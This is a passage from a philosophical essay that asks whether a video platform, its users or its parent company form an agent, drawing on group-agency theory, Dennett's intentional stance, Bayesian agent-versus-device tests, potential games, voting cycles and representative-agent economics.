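But Pettit's argument is about how people recognise group agents, and it leaves room for agents that nobody can bargain with, such as an ant colony. A platform and its users cannot make promises as a group, so they are not the kind of agent that a company is, but they could still be a simpler kind. Impersonal evidence may also be easier to get for a platform than for the groups Pettit had in mind, because the company records almost everything that happens on the platform and can change one part to see how the rest responds.

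### Who decided on viewing time?

If the company is an agent and the software with its users cannot even make a promise, it is natural to think of the platform as something the company uses. The company's managers choose the coded objective. A weekly chart shows them how many minutes people watched, and the company earns money by showing advertisements during those minutes. Someone who explains the viewers' late nights by saying that "the algorithm wanted it" leaves out the managers' decision to use minutes watched rather than some other number. They may also leave out that the managers later saw the effects and decided to carry on.

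Suppose advertisers stop paying for time spent on the site and pay only when a viewer buys something. Software that ranks by viewing time will keep promoting whatever people watch longest, so the company will probably retrain it to predict purchases. On this account, the software kept its goal only as long as that goal served the company's, while the company pursued revenue throughout. In this respect, the software resembles the robot that did something else whenever the woman with the radio changed her mind.

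The company also has more ways to pursue its goals than the software, which can only change which videos it shows. If people tire of videos altogether, the company can buy a games studio, lobby for a tax break or sell the site. An observer would learn more about the goal of all this activity from the company's accounts than from the ranking model.

In *The social turn of artificial intelligence*, Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman (2021) accept the premise of the instrument view. They describe a recommender system as pursuing a goal that comes from outside it, "perhaps to increase traffic and advertising revenue".

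### Is the company a fiction too?

Someone who denies that a platform and its users form an agent may find it hard to accept that a company is one, since a company is also many people with their own reasons for taking part. *Methodological individualists* hold that social events should be explained by what individuals think and do. List and Pettit accept this and believe it is compatible with group agents. Spiegel believes that once we have described how individuals coordinate their intentions, there is no further group agent to describe. On her view, a sentence about what "Facebook" did is convenient shorthand for what individuals did.

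List's main argument for taking such sentences literally is that social scientists need them. Economists explain what firms do by treating each firm as a rational agent that seeks profit, and scholars of international relations treat states in a similar way. Physicists believe in gravity because they need it to explain how things move. List argues that if social scientists likewise need group agents to explain how organisations behave, we have a provisional reason to believe in group agents. This reason does not extend to every crowd, because ascribing an aim to the pedestrians who happen to be on a street would explain nothing about them.

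Spiegel replies that a description can be useful without implying that anything more exists. The laws of thermodynamics are simpler than a description of every particle in a gas, yet physicists can derive them from the behaviour of the particles. She suggests that with enough research we could increasingly describe what groups do in terms of their members, even if the descriptions became very long.

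Her analogy seems to support List's view more than her own. A physicist can explain a gas's temperature by the motion of its particles without concluding that the gas has no temperature. Likewise, a complete account of who said what in the boardroom would explain how the company came to launch its page of short videos, but the company would still have launched it.

Spiegel also doubts that the discursive dilemma supports group minds. If majority voting produces a contradiction, we could say that the group has failed to form, or we could relax the conditions that led to the contradiction. In practice, she points out, members often just accept the outcome, as Boris and Carla do when they go along with the launch because they agreed to the procedure. But List and Pettit can accept all of this, because they never claimed that anything besides the directors and their procedure produces the board's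 judgement.

Pettit also replies to people who think group agents are fictions. In *Group Agents are not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions* (2014), he rejects the claims that talk of group agency is only a metaphor, that a group is a front for certain individuals, and that social theory could do without group agents.

The voting example shows what is wrong with treating a company as a front for its members, although the idea of a front is most tempting for companies. Suppose the launch also depends on whether the servers can cope, and each director doubts just one of the three claims, a different one in each case. Every claim then passes by two votes to one, so the board approves the launch even though all three directors think it would be a mistake. List notes that such cases are possible. When the press office announces that the company believes the time is right for short videos,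 the company isn't a front for Asha, Boris or Carla, because none of them believes it.

Spiegel's argument about punishment is stronger. American regulators fined Facebook around five billion dollars for privacy violations, chiefly in connection with Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had collected data on about 87 million users without their consent. Spiegel points out that such a fine may harm an employee who loses her job or an investor, even if neither knew about the violations. She argues that the penalty always falls on individuals in the end. She would prefer rules that make named people answerable for particular tasks.

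This is a serious complaint about corporate fines, but it does not show that companies are unreal, just as a father is no less real because a fine on him also falls partly on his children. Looking only for guilty individuals can also leave no one adequately held responsible for a serious harm. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran it, but List recounts that no one was ever found legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. He and Pettit would hold both the company and its members responsible, partly to give the members a reason to change how the company works.

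Even if Spiegel is right that companies are not agents, the instrument view would need only a small change. The platform would be an instrument of the managers and shareholders instead of the company, and saying "the algorithm wanted it" would still hide a decision made by people.

### Can an instrument make its own choices?

The system-level reply to the instrument view is that choosing a system's goal is different from choosing its actions. Cristianini and colleagues used the example of migrating eels to make this point. The managers of the video site chose viewing time as its goal, but none of them chose to show a woman with a dripping tap a video about a plumber's apprenticeship. The comparison with the steered robot fails here because the woman with the radio decides every movement the robot makes.

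The reply is correct, but the platform could still be an instrument. A saleswoman who works on commission decides whom to call and what to say, so she is an agent, and the company uses her to raise its sales. If the commission is so generous that she starts misleading pensioners, the directors cannot excuse themselves by saying they never told her to. The platform could likewise choose its own actions and still serve the company's ends. The instrument view is therefore wrong if it means that a company's tools can never be agents, but this doesn't affect its point about hidden decisions.

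List himself extends agency beyond people and organisations. He regards group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence, with people in place of electronics. He thinks an AI system with enough autonomy is an agent distinct from its designers, owners and operators, though some weaker systems may be only advanced tools. He compares the makers of such an autonomous system to parents, who are not normally responsible for what their adult children do.

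The comparison with parents and their grown-up daughter does not suit a company that runs a video site, because the company can revise its recommender system's goals every few months and collects the revenue the system brings in. List allows that people can be responsible for what an AI system does if they knowingly operate it, authorise its use or design it. The company's staff do all of these things. So even if the recommender system is an agent in List's sense, the people who run it are still responsible for what it does.

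List's theory also distinguishes two candidates that the instrument view tends to treat alike, the software alone and the software together with its users. Members make up a group agent, whereas engineers only cause an AI system to exist and behave as it does. The software could therefore be an agent without its users, as a robot can be. For the software and its users to be a *group* agent, the users would have to be organised somewhat as a company's staff are. Mixed cases are harder to classify. The agenda for the University of Oxford's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025) included a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether a group agent made up of humans and AI could be blameworthy. A company whose directors rely on a model's forecasts may already be a modest example of such a group, since some of what the company believes about its viewers is stored in software.

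Cristianini and colleagues have a stronger argument against the instrument view than the one about eels. They start from the possibility that a social machine's goal will drift as new participants join. Executives might want to keep outrageous material off a social network, but nobody has a general method for designing incentives that will make millions of people comply. Cristianini and colleagues therefore ask whether it is reasonable to expect a company to stop fake news from circulating on a system that it "cannot steer".

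A platform's behaviour can change when new people join it, which is a real difficulty for anyone who thinks of it as a simple tool. The company that runs the video site may never have foreseen that uploaders would pad their videos, and it may not know how to make them stop without causing some other trouble. How much control companies have in practice is a matter for evidence. But a company that can't steer a system towards a particular result may still be able to stop it pursuing the present one. The video site's managers, for example, can stop ranking videos by how long people will watch them.

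## The case that agency depends on which description predicts best

The uploader of the three-minute guide has never met the site's managers and cannot read its code, but he wants to know whether his next video should last three minutes or fourteen. If he supposes that the site wants people to keep watching, he will choose fourteen, and he will probably be right about which length the site promotes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that this kind of predictive success entitles us to treat something as an agent, an idea that dates from his *Intentional Systems* (1971).

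Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, you work from its material and the laws of physics, as you would with a rock sliding down a slope. From the *design stance*, you ignore the physics and assume it will do what its makers built it to do, as most people do with an alarm clock. From the *intentional stance*, you treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly.

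A physicist could in principle predict the video site's front page for tomorrow from the electric charges in the company's servers. An engineer who knows that the software estimates viewing minutes and sorts videos by them can predict the page from that design. The uploader has to rely on the intentional stance.

People can describe almost anything in terms of wants, so Dennett reserved the term "intentional system" for things whose behaviour is "most efficiently predicted" from the intentional stance (quoted in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, 2011). Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, apply this to three of his examples. You would still need Newton's laws to explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, even if you said that it wants to reach the ground. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near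 the set temperature" are about equally simple. A neural network that plays Go well is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, and "it wants to win" is a much shorter guide to its moves.

### Is a useful description a true one?

A description can be useful and still be a fiction. Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of what it is to have a belief. One is that having a belief is like having a virus, an internal matter of fact that an observer can guess at. The other is that it is more like having style or talent. Dennett's own position was in between, and *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) calls it "mild realism".

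Dennett's main example is a picture made of 900 dots, printed as a row of black bars on white with some random errors. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there are few errors, sending "ten black, ten white, and so on, with the following exceptions" takes far fewer. With enough errors, the list of exceptions gets so long that this description saves nothing. Dennett held that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody has thought of that description.

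The same test works for a site that has made a thousand choices between two videos. Listing the choices takes 1,000 bits. If in 900 cases the site showed the video that people would watch longer, then stating that rule and listing the 100 exceptions takes about 470 bits plus the length of the rule. This description is much shorter, but only for someone who already knows which video in each pair people would watch longer.

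### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation, leaving out the design stance for simplicity. In their terms, a *device* is a rule that takes everything that has gone in and out of a system so far and gives a probability for each possible next output. They describe an *agent* by the quantity it optimises. From that quantity and a model of the surroundings, an observer works out the best action at each step and expects the agent to take it, apart from occasional lapses. Each hypothesis is a weighted average over many rules or many goals, so the observer needn't guess the right one in advance. If the two hypotheses start at even odds, Bayes' rule gives

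P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Each agent's goal is to reach a particular balloon. Each device reacts only to its last move and whatever is directly in front of it, which still allows more than a hundred trillion different rules. Each score below is the negative logarithm of a path's probability under one hypothesis. A lower score is better, and each point of difference changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

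| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon by a detour | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device |

The direct route is about 940 times more likely under the agent hypothesis. The detour took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but it is still evidence for an agent, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and simple reactions would rarely lead there.

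When the triangle follows a random path, the calculation gives a 92 per cent probability that it is a device, although the device hypothesis predicts its moves very badly. Bayes' rule only ranks the descriptions that the observer supplies, so the method could classify a platform as an agent merely because the alternative predicted its behaviour even worse.

The result also depends on which kinds of agent the observer allows for. On another path, the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns towards a different one. If agents must keep a single goal, the agent hypothesis scores 92.14, which is worse than the device hypothesis at 64.49. If agents may occasionally change goals, it scores 30.30, which is much better. Similarly, if a video site's managers switched its target from viewing time to purchases, an observer who assumes a single goal would see a poor agent, while one who allows for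 changes would see a good agent with a new goal.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, point out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grid worlds. The same calculation applies to a site with millions of viewers, but such a site is much harder to model.

### Ten tests of a recommender system

Suppose an observer tests a recommender system under ten changed conditions, such as new viewers or unfamiliar subjects. In each test, the system chooses between two videos, one of which will get more watch time, and it picks that video in nine of the ten tests. Her agent hypothesis is that the system pursues watch time and picks that video with probability 0.9. Her device hypothesis is that it follows some rule unrelated to watch time, so the probability is 0.5.

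Agent: 0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.0387

Device: 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098

The results are about 40 times more likely if the system is an agent than if it is not. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 9 that it is an agent should now put the odds at 40 to 9, or about 4.4 to 1.

A colleague then notices that the video with more watch time was also the longer video in all ten pairs. She suggests a different device, which shows the longer video nine times out of ten. This hypothesis gives the results the same probability as the agent hypothesis. If it replaces the original device hypothesis, the tests favour neither hypothesis and the odds return to 1 to 9.

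This slightly understates the case for an agent, because the colleague chose her rule after seeing the results. Suppose "show the longer video" was one of fifty rules that seemed equally plausible beforehand, and the other forty-nine predict no better than a coin toss. The odds then favor an agent by about 2.5 to 1. Further tests, using pairs in which people watch the shorter video for longer, would soon distinguish the two hypotheses.

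But no test could distinguish the agent from a device that follows the rule "estimate how long people will watch each video, and usually show the one with the highest estimate", if the device's estimates are as good as the agent's. This is an input-output rule, and roughly what the engineers wrote. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that if the device hypothesis covers every possible computer program, it includes programs that imitate agents. Describing an agent as a device then adds only a fixed length to the description, that of the imitating program, so the agent hypothesis's advantage can never exceed that length, however long the observer watches.

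They also consider penalising devices for the time they take to compute. This can cause the opposite problem, because their scheme doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so everything may look like an agent. They suggest doubling the penalty for the length of the agent's goal to compensate. Observers should be modest about the result, since they can change it by adjusting the penalty.

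The design stance is a stronger alternative to the intentional stance for a recommender system than for an animal, because software usually comes with a specification. The uploader makes predictions by supposing that the site wants people to watch. An engineer who knows that the model was built to show people what they will watch longest can make all the same predictions without that supposition.

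Nobody wrote a specification for the system formed by the platform and its users, so the intentional stance may be more useful there. Treating the whole system as one agent that pursues viewing time correctly predicts that videos will get longer, but so does treating each uploader as an agent who wants views on a site that promotes whatever people watch longest, and the second prediction is just as easy to make. The two descriptions lead to different predictions if a video about dripping taps becomes a hit. If uploaders each want views, fifty of them may copy it in the hope of taking one another's viewers, whereas a single agent trying to raise total viewing time would have most of them film something else.

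### When a number in a machine is a belief

Agents are supposed to have beliefs as well as goals, and an observer who watches only behaviour can attribute whatever beliefs make the prediction work. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, set a stricter test. They assume that we know how a machine's internal state changes with each input, and check whether those changes are consistent with rational thought. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of choosing actions without seeing the full situation.)

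The test has two conditions. First, an *interpretation map* must assign each internal state a set of probabilities about something the machine cannot observe, and these probabilities must change with each new input as Bayes' rule requires. Second, the machine's output in each state must be the best action for some goal, given those probabilities.

For example, say the software of a video site keeps one number for each viewer, starting at 0.5. When she finishes a long video, the number rises to 0.8. Could it be the probability that she is relaxed rather than in a hurry? If relaxed viewers finish long videos 80% of the time and hurried viewers 20%, Bayes' rule does give 0.8 after one finished video. After a second, it gives

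0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.94.

This interpretation remains possible if the software's number also changes to 0.94. If the number changes to 0.9 instead, the interpretation fails, though a different one might work.

The software also has to act on the number. Suppose a relaxed viewer watches a long video for ten minutes and a hurried viewer watches it for two, while either watches a short video for five. If only the next video matters, the long one yields more expected viewing time whenever the probability that the viewer is relaxed exceeds 0.375. Software that switches to long videos at that point behaves as if it had a belief about her mood and wanted her to watch for longer.

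The code doesn't have to mention moods, and the belief can be false. For example, the viewer may have stopped watching because the doorbell rang. Biehl and Virgo require the machine's reasoning to be consistent, but its model of the world can be wrong. They also require exact updating by Bayes' rule, which large recommender systems probably don't achieve. They chose strict conditions to be precise, and don't claim that the conditions suit most real agents.

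Without conditions on the internal state, the test becomes very easy to pass. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) assume an observer who knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The observer may attribute to the system any combination of goal and beliefs that would make those responses optimal. They show that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. A rock, for example, can be given the goal that the sun rise tomorrow, because lying still serves that goal as well as anything else it could do. Systems generally have many interpretations, and more observations would not narrow them down, since the observer already knows all of the system's possible responses.

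This theory permits some odd interpretations. The goal is for a certain success to happen at least once. After that, nothing the system does matters, so a good strategy need only suit the case in which the success hasn't happened yet. An observer can therefore always interpret the system as assuming that it has failed so far, unless limits on memory get in the way. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) gives the mathematics for this result. For example, if a site keeps recommending repair guides to a woman who has mended her tap, an observer might interpret the site as wanting the tap mended and believing that it still drips.

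Dennett's test at least rules out attributing an interest in the sunrise to the rock, since doing so doesn't help anyone predict where the rock will be. Such a goal is like Dennett's "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost. That point is exactly defined but has no use in science.

### Where would a platform's beliefs be?

Any belief a platform has about what a viewer will watch tonight would have to be in its model's *parameters* and the viewer's record together. The parameters are the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts viewing well. The site acts on these predictions, as Biehl and Virgo's second condition requires. But if engineers retrain the model once a day, the parameters stay the same between retrainings, however many people click. Each viewer's record, which the model takes as an input, changes from minute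 to minute.

The logs of everything viewers have done are too easy to interpret as beliefs. Anyone can choose a theory of viewers, apply Bayes' rule to the full log and call the result the platform's belief. Each new entry will then change the belief as it should, because the person interpreting the log is doing the updating. This interpretation meets the first condition whatever theory is chosen. Only the second condition could rule out a theory, but it can't do so here because a log does not act.

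The users have beliefs in the ordinary sense. Ben knows about tiles, and many uploaders have learned that long videos do well. If the users are part of the agent, the uploaders' beliefs are part of its internal state, and perhaps add up to a belief that long videos hold people's attention. But those beliefs would have to lead to actions that serve the goal of the whole, and the fifty copies of the tap video make that doubtful.

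### What an observer has to decide first

Looking for a platform's beliefs requires deciding where the agent ends and its surroundings begin. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that agency always depends on such decisions. They start from an account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that each condition requires the observer to make a choice, and they call the four choices together a *reference frame*.

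An observer could draw a program's boundary around its whole neural network or around only the last few layers, so that the earlier layers become something like its eyes. Whether a system is the source of its actions also depends on which causes the observer considers. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the wall is not the source of its own collapse. The video site's software seems to be the source of the rankings if the observer considers only clicks and rankings, but slightly less so if she also considers the managers' choice of objective.

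Goals are no easier to identify. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of doing so, and a goal that values all outcomes equally is consistent with any behaviour. Similarly, software that has finished training may show different videos to different viewers while always giving the same response to the same record. It adapts if a change in output counts as adapting, but not if the rule that produces the output must change.

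Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof for later. They also call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Someone asking why Anna saw a video about tiling has good reason to draw the boundary around the software and its records, as a tax inspector does to draw it around the company.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One difficulty is how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs towards a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. A video site may pursue minutes watched, minutes watched by people who see the advertisements, or revenue. While all three rise together, the site's behaviour fits each of them. An experiment in which one rises and another falls can rule some out, but an observer can always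 propose a more specific goal.

Calculating the best move is also difficult when two mice compete for the same cheese, because each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. The work grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A video site and its many uploaders also respond to one another.

Researchers can instead look for goals inside a system. Xu and Rivera trained classifiers that could identify, from a language model's internal activity, whether it had learned from sparse or plentiful feedback. They treat this as a clue to goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this approach can work. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given only a network's weights did no better than chance at identifying its task. This is weak evidence against Xu and Rivera, who examined the activity of a large model rather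 than the weights of toy ones.

Rajcic and Søgaard's conceptual argument is better. A mouse can learn to find cheese by looking for something yellow, so it need not represent cheese internally. Likewise, a video site's software might reliably increase revenue even though its code tracks only viewing minutes. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can still be useful if people are open about the assumptions behind them.

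### Does observer-relative agency settle anything?

If agency depends on the observer, the question of whether a platform is an agent may seem to have no useful answer. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that Abel and colleagues make agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself". In practice, a company's lawyer could choose a frame in which users do everything and the company does nothing. People are also quick to see goals where there are none. Even simple patterns of motion can give an impression of purpose, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts.

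Kagan and colleagues prefer to look at how a system processes information. They distinguish systems that merely react, systems that have a memory but follow fixed rules, and systems whose rules change as a result of their own activity. They argue that this last feature is necessary for agency but not sufficient. A recommender system that automatically retrains on clicks from its own recommendations seems to meet this condition. If engineers have to start each round of retraining, the answer may depend on whether they count as part of the system, which is the boundary problem again. Even thermostats are hard to classify, since Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats among systems that merely react and "bang bang" thermostats, another name for the same thing, among systems with a memory.

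A better reply is that observers choose their descriptions but not how well those descriptions predict. If the uploader bets that the site will promote his longer video, and a friend who thinks it ranks videos alphabetically bets on the shorter one, the uploader will probably win, however strongly the friend prefers his own description.

Dennett made a similar point with a story about Martians, which Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces. The Martians are such good physicists that they can predict stock prices from the movements of particles, without thinking of anyone as buying or selling. Dennett held that they would still be missing something. On the video site, they could predict every recommendation without noticing that nearly all of them were the videos people would watch longest. So they would have to redo their calculations whenever the company replaced its servers,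 while the uploader could keep predicting as before.

A fact can be relative without being a matter of opinion. A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour on a train going at 100 moves at 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the track. Physicists can convert one speed into the other, but Abel and colleagues have not yet defined their frames precisely enough for anyone to convert claims about agency from one frame to another.

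On this view, the software and the company can both be agents, and which one to treat as an agent depends on what you want to predict. To predict what Anna will see tonight, it helps to suppose that the software aims to keep her watching. But supposing that the company aims to make money is more useful for predicting whether the site will still rank by viewing time once advertisers pay only for sales. Neither prediction establishes who is responsible for Anna's late nights, nor does a lawyer's choice to describe the software or the company as the agent.

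## When the choices of many participants add up to one goal

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith described a merchant who invests at home because it feels safer, and who thereby helps his country's industry as though an invisible hand had guided him. Economists have since used "invisible hand" for the idea that people who pursue only their own interests can produce a result that is good for society. The separate choices of a platform's users can also reliably push one quantity up or down, as if that were the crowd's goal, but this happens only under special conditions. The quantity may be one that none of the users cares about.

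### Four drivers and two roads

Four drivers travel from the same village to the same town every morning. Road A is short but narrow, so each driver's trip takes as many minutes as there are drivers on the road. Road B always takes 4 minutes. Each driver wants only to arrive quickly.

If all four drivers start on road B, one can cut her journey to 1 minute by switching to road A. A second can then cut his to 2 minutes, and a third to 3. The fourth would take 4 minutes on either road, so the drivers settle with three or four of them on road A.

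None of them is thinking about the others, yet their moves steadily lower a single number. The economist Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973 how to calculate it for *congestion games*, in which the cost of using something depends on how many people use it. For each road, you add up the cost to one driver if she were alone there, the cost to each driver if there were two, and so on up to the actual number. *Improving approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (2020) gives the general formula. With n drivers on road A, it comes to

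potential = (1 + 2 + … + n) + 4(4 − n) = n(n + 1)/2 + 4(4 − n).

| Drivers on road A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | 16 | 13 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Total driving time | 16 | 13 | 12 | 13 | 16 |

When the second driver joins road A, his own time falls by 2 minutes, from 4 to 2, and the potential also falls by 2, from 13 to 11. In 1996, Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley named games with such a function *potential games*. *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games* (2024) defines an *exact* potential as one that changes by exactly as much as a player's own cost whenever that player alone changes their choice. Every selfish improvement therefore lowers the potential, and because there are finitely many ways to arrange four drivers, the improvements must end. They end at a *Nash equilibrium*, where nobody can do better by changing alone.

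An observer could predict where the drivers will end up by treating them as one agent that minimises the potential. That would be an odd goal, because minimising the potential doesn't minimise total driving time. Total driving time is lowest with two drivers on road A, but the drivers don't stay in that arrangement. All four may end up on A, which adds 2 minutes to the trips of two drivers without shortening anyone else's.

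A crowd also pursues its potential in a short-sighted way. Suppose two friends use an old messaging app, which is worth 1 to each of them. A newer app would be worth 2 to each if they both used it, but they get nothing if they use different apps. This game also has a potential, and the friends' moves raise it because they are seeking benefits rather than avoiding costs. The potential is 1 if both use the old app, 2 if both use the new one and 0 if they use different apps. Neither friend gains by switching alone, so they can stay on the old app for years. A single agent that wanted the higher potential would switch them both at once.

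*Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (2011) explains that an equilibrium is a *local* minimum of the potential: no single move lowers the potential, though a lower point may exist elsewhere. It also cites a proof that finding an equilibrium can be as hard as any other search for a local minimum. No known method is fast for all such searches, so a large crowd may take a very long time to settle even if every move is an improvement.

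Many games have no potential. Monderer and Shapley proved that every game with an exact potential has the same structure as some congestion game, and many ordinary rivalries don't have that structure. Suppose one uploader films either taps or tiles and wants a subject to himself, while a copycat wants to film whatever the first is filming. When both are filming taps, the first switches to tiles and the copycat follows. The first then goes back to taps, the copycat follows again, and they are where they started. Each of the four moves benefited the person who made it, so a potential would have had to improve four times and still end at its original value, which is impossible.

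### A toll that gives the crowd a chosen goal

Now suppose the local council wants to minimise total driving time. When there are n drivers on road A, it charges each of them a toll worth n − 1 minutes. This is the delay each driver causes, because she slows each of the other n − 1 by a minute. A driver on A now bears a cost of n + (n − 1), or 2n − 1, and the potential becomes

(1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2n − 1)) + 4(4 − n) = n² + 4(4 − n).

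This equals the total driving time. A third driver would face a cost of 5 on road A, so she stays on B, and traffic settles with two drivers on A. The drivers are as selfish as before, but their moves now lower the quantity the council chose.

This is an example of *mechanism design*, the part of game theory that starts with a desired result and works backwards to rules under which self-interested people will produce it. Cristianini and Scantamburlo consider linking each participant's interests to those of the whole a crucial problem in designing an autonomous social machine. The incentives can be rewards as well as charges. They cite Enschede, a Dutch city that invested 36 million euros in an app that rewards residents for cycling or walking.

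The council's goal still differs from the drivers' goal. Without the toll, and with three drivers on road A, the journeys take 13 minutes in all. With the toll they take 12, but the two drivers on A each pay the equivalent of a minute in money, so the total time and tolls are equivalent to 14 minutes. Unless the council gives the money back, the drivers as a group are worse off than they were without the toll. The toll works only if the council knows how delays build up on each road and how drivers weigh money against time, and it won't influence a driver whose employer pays it.

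### Three viewers who cannot agree on a ranking

Adding up what people want can fail even when none of them interferes with another. Suppose the video site has one slot at the top of a page that three viewers all see. The table shows how many minutes each viewer would watch of each of three videos.

| Viewer | Tiling | Football | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Ben | 1 | 12 | 8 |
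| Chloe | 5 | 3 | 7 |

If the viewers vote on two videos at a time, each for the one they would watch longer, tiling beats football by two votes to one, with Anna and Chloe voting for it. Football beats cooking with the votes of Anna and Ben, but cooking beats tiling with the votes of Ben and Chloe. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

Each viewer has a sensible ranking, but no single ranking fits all three majorities. A *utility function* gives each option a number, and the agent prefers options with higher numbers. To fit the majorities, it would have to give tiling a higher number than football, football a higher number than cooking, and cooking a higher number than tiling, which is impossible. A site that replaced the video whenever a majority preferred another would never stop replacing it. The directors in the discursive dilemma had a similar problem with their beliefs.

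Cycles are not inevitable. If viewers were choosing between versions of a repair guide lasting 3, 8 and 14 minutes, each would probably have a favourite length and like the others less the further they were from it. Such preferences are called *single-peaked*. When an odd number of viewers have them, the middle viewer's favourite wins every vote. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions for all possible rankings, but Duncan Black showed that majority voting gives consistent results when preferences are single-peaked. A crowd of viewers could therefore have a consistent collective preference about the length of videos but none about their subject.

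### One shopper who stands for everyone

Economists often treat all the consumers in a country as a single "representative" consumer, whose purchases are everyone's purchases added together. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argues that this has no plausible justification, even if every real consumer is perfectly rational.

Suppose Anna and Ben each spend £30 a month on hot drinks. Anna mainly wants coffee and buys tea when she has money to spare, and Ben's preferences are the reverse. Prices change between the first month and the second.

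| | First month: coffee £2, tea £1 | Second month: coffee £1, tea £2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 15 coffees | 12 coffees, 9 teas |
| Ben | 9 coffees, 12 teas | 15 teas |
| Together | 24 coffees, 12 teas | 12 coffees, 24 teas |

Anna and Ben each choose consistently. Anna seems to like the second month's drinks better, but she could not have afforded them in the first month, when they would have cost her £33. Ben likewise could not have afforded his first month's drinks at the second month's prices.

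The combined purchases make no sense as one shopper's choices, because she would have to prefer each month's drinks to the other month's. In the first month, she had £60 and could have bought the second month's drinks for £48, but she chose the first month's. In the second month, she could have bought the first month's drinks for £48, but she chose the second month's.

In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved how general the problem is. Kirman explains that only three properties of rational individual demand are sure to carry over to total demand: it doesn't jump when prices change slightly, the value of what people want to buy equals the value of what they want to sell, and only relative prices matter. Debreu showed that almost any pattern of demand with these properties could come from some population of rational consumers. A market of rational consumers may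 therefore have several equilibria, and after a small disturbance it may move away from an equilibrium instead of returning to it.

Kirman and Koch found that the problem remains even when all consumers have the same preferences and almost the same income. Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, found that an agent that inherits the structure of its population's preferences exists only under strong restrictions. One restriction is that each person's utility is linear in what they receive, so that a tenth cup of coffee is worth as much as the first.

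Even a representative consumer that fits the data can mislead, because it may stop fitting when the rules change. Kirman gives the example of a stricter limit on buying shares with borrowed money, which affects only some investors. An economist can construct one representative investor for the market before the change and another for the market after it, but the two will differ, so the economist cannot use the first to predict the effect of the change.

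The representative's preferences may also be the opposite of everyone's. The economist Michael Jerison constructed a case in which the representative consumer prefers one situation to another, while both of the people it represents prefer the second. In a milder version of this problem, the drivers' potential is lower with four drivers on road A than with two, although no driver is better off. A goal inferred from a crowd's behaviour may therefore not show what is good for the crowd.

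Modelling many people as one agent can also make that agent look cleverer than any of them. Total consumer spending in the United States is much smoother than income, which puzzled economists who had modelled all consumers as one. Some tried to explain this by assuming that the single consumer looked very far ahead when considering future income. Richard Clarida produced similar smoothness by modelling a population of ordinary savers of different ages. An observer who treats a platform and its users as one agent could make the same mistake and credit that agent with patience that neither the platform nor any user has.

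Kirman accepts that crowds can be orderly, because individual irregularities can cancel out if people differ enough. When the price of coffee rises, one person may suddenly give it up at £2 and another at £2.10, so total sales fall gradually even though each person stops all at once. Jean-Michel Grandmont found that if preferences are spread widely enough, total demand behaves well even if people do not choose rationally, as long as they stay within their budgets. But his result depends on assumptions about how the population varies, which individual rationality alone does not guarantee.

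### Can a market have a utility function?

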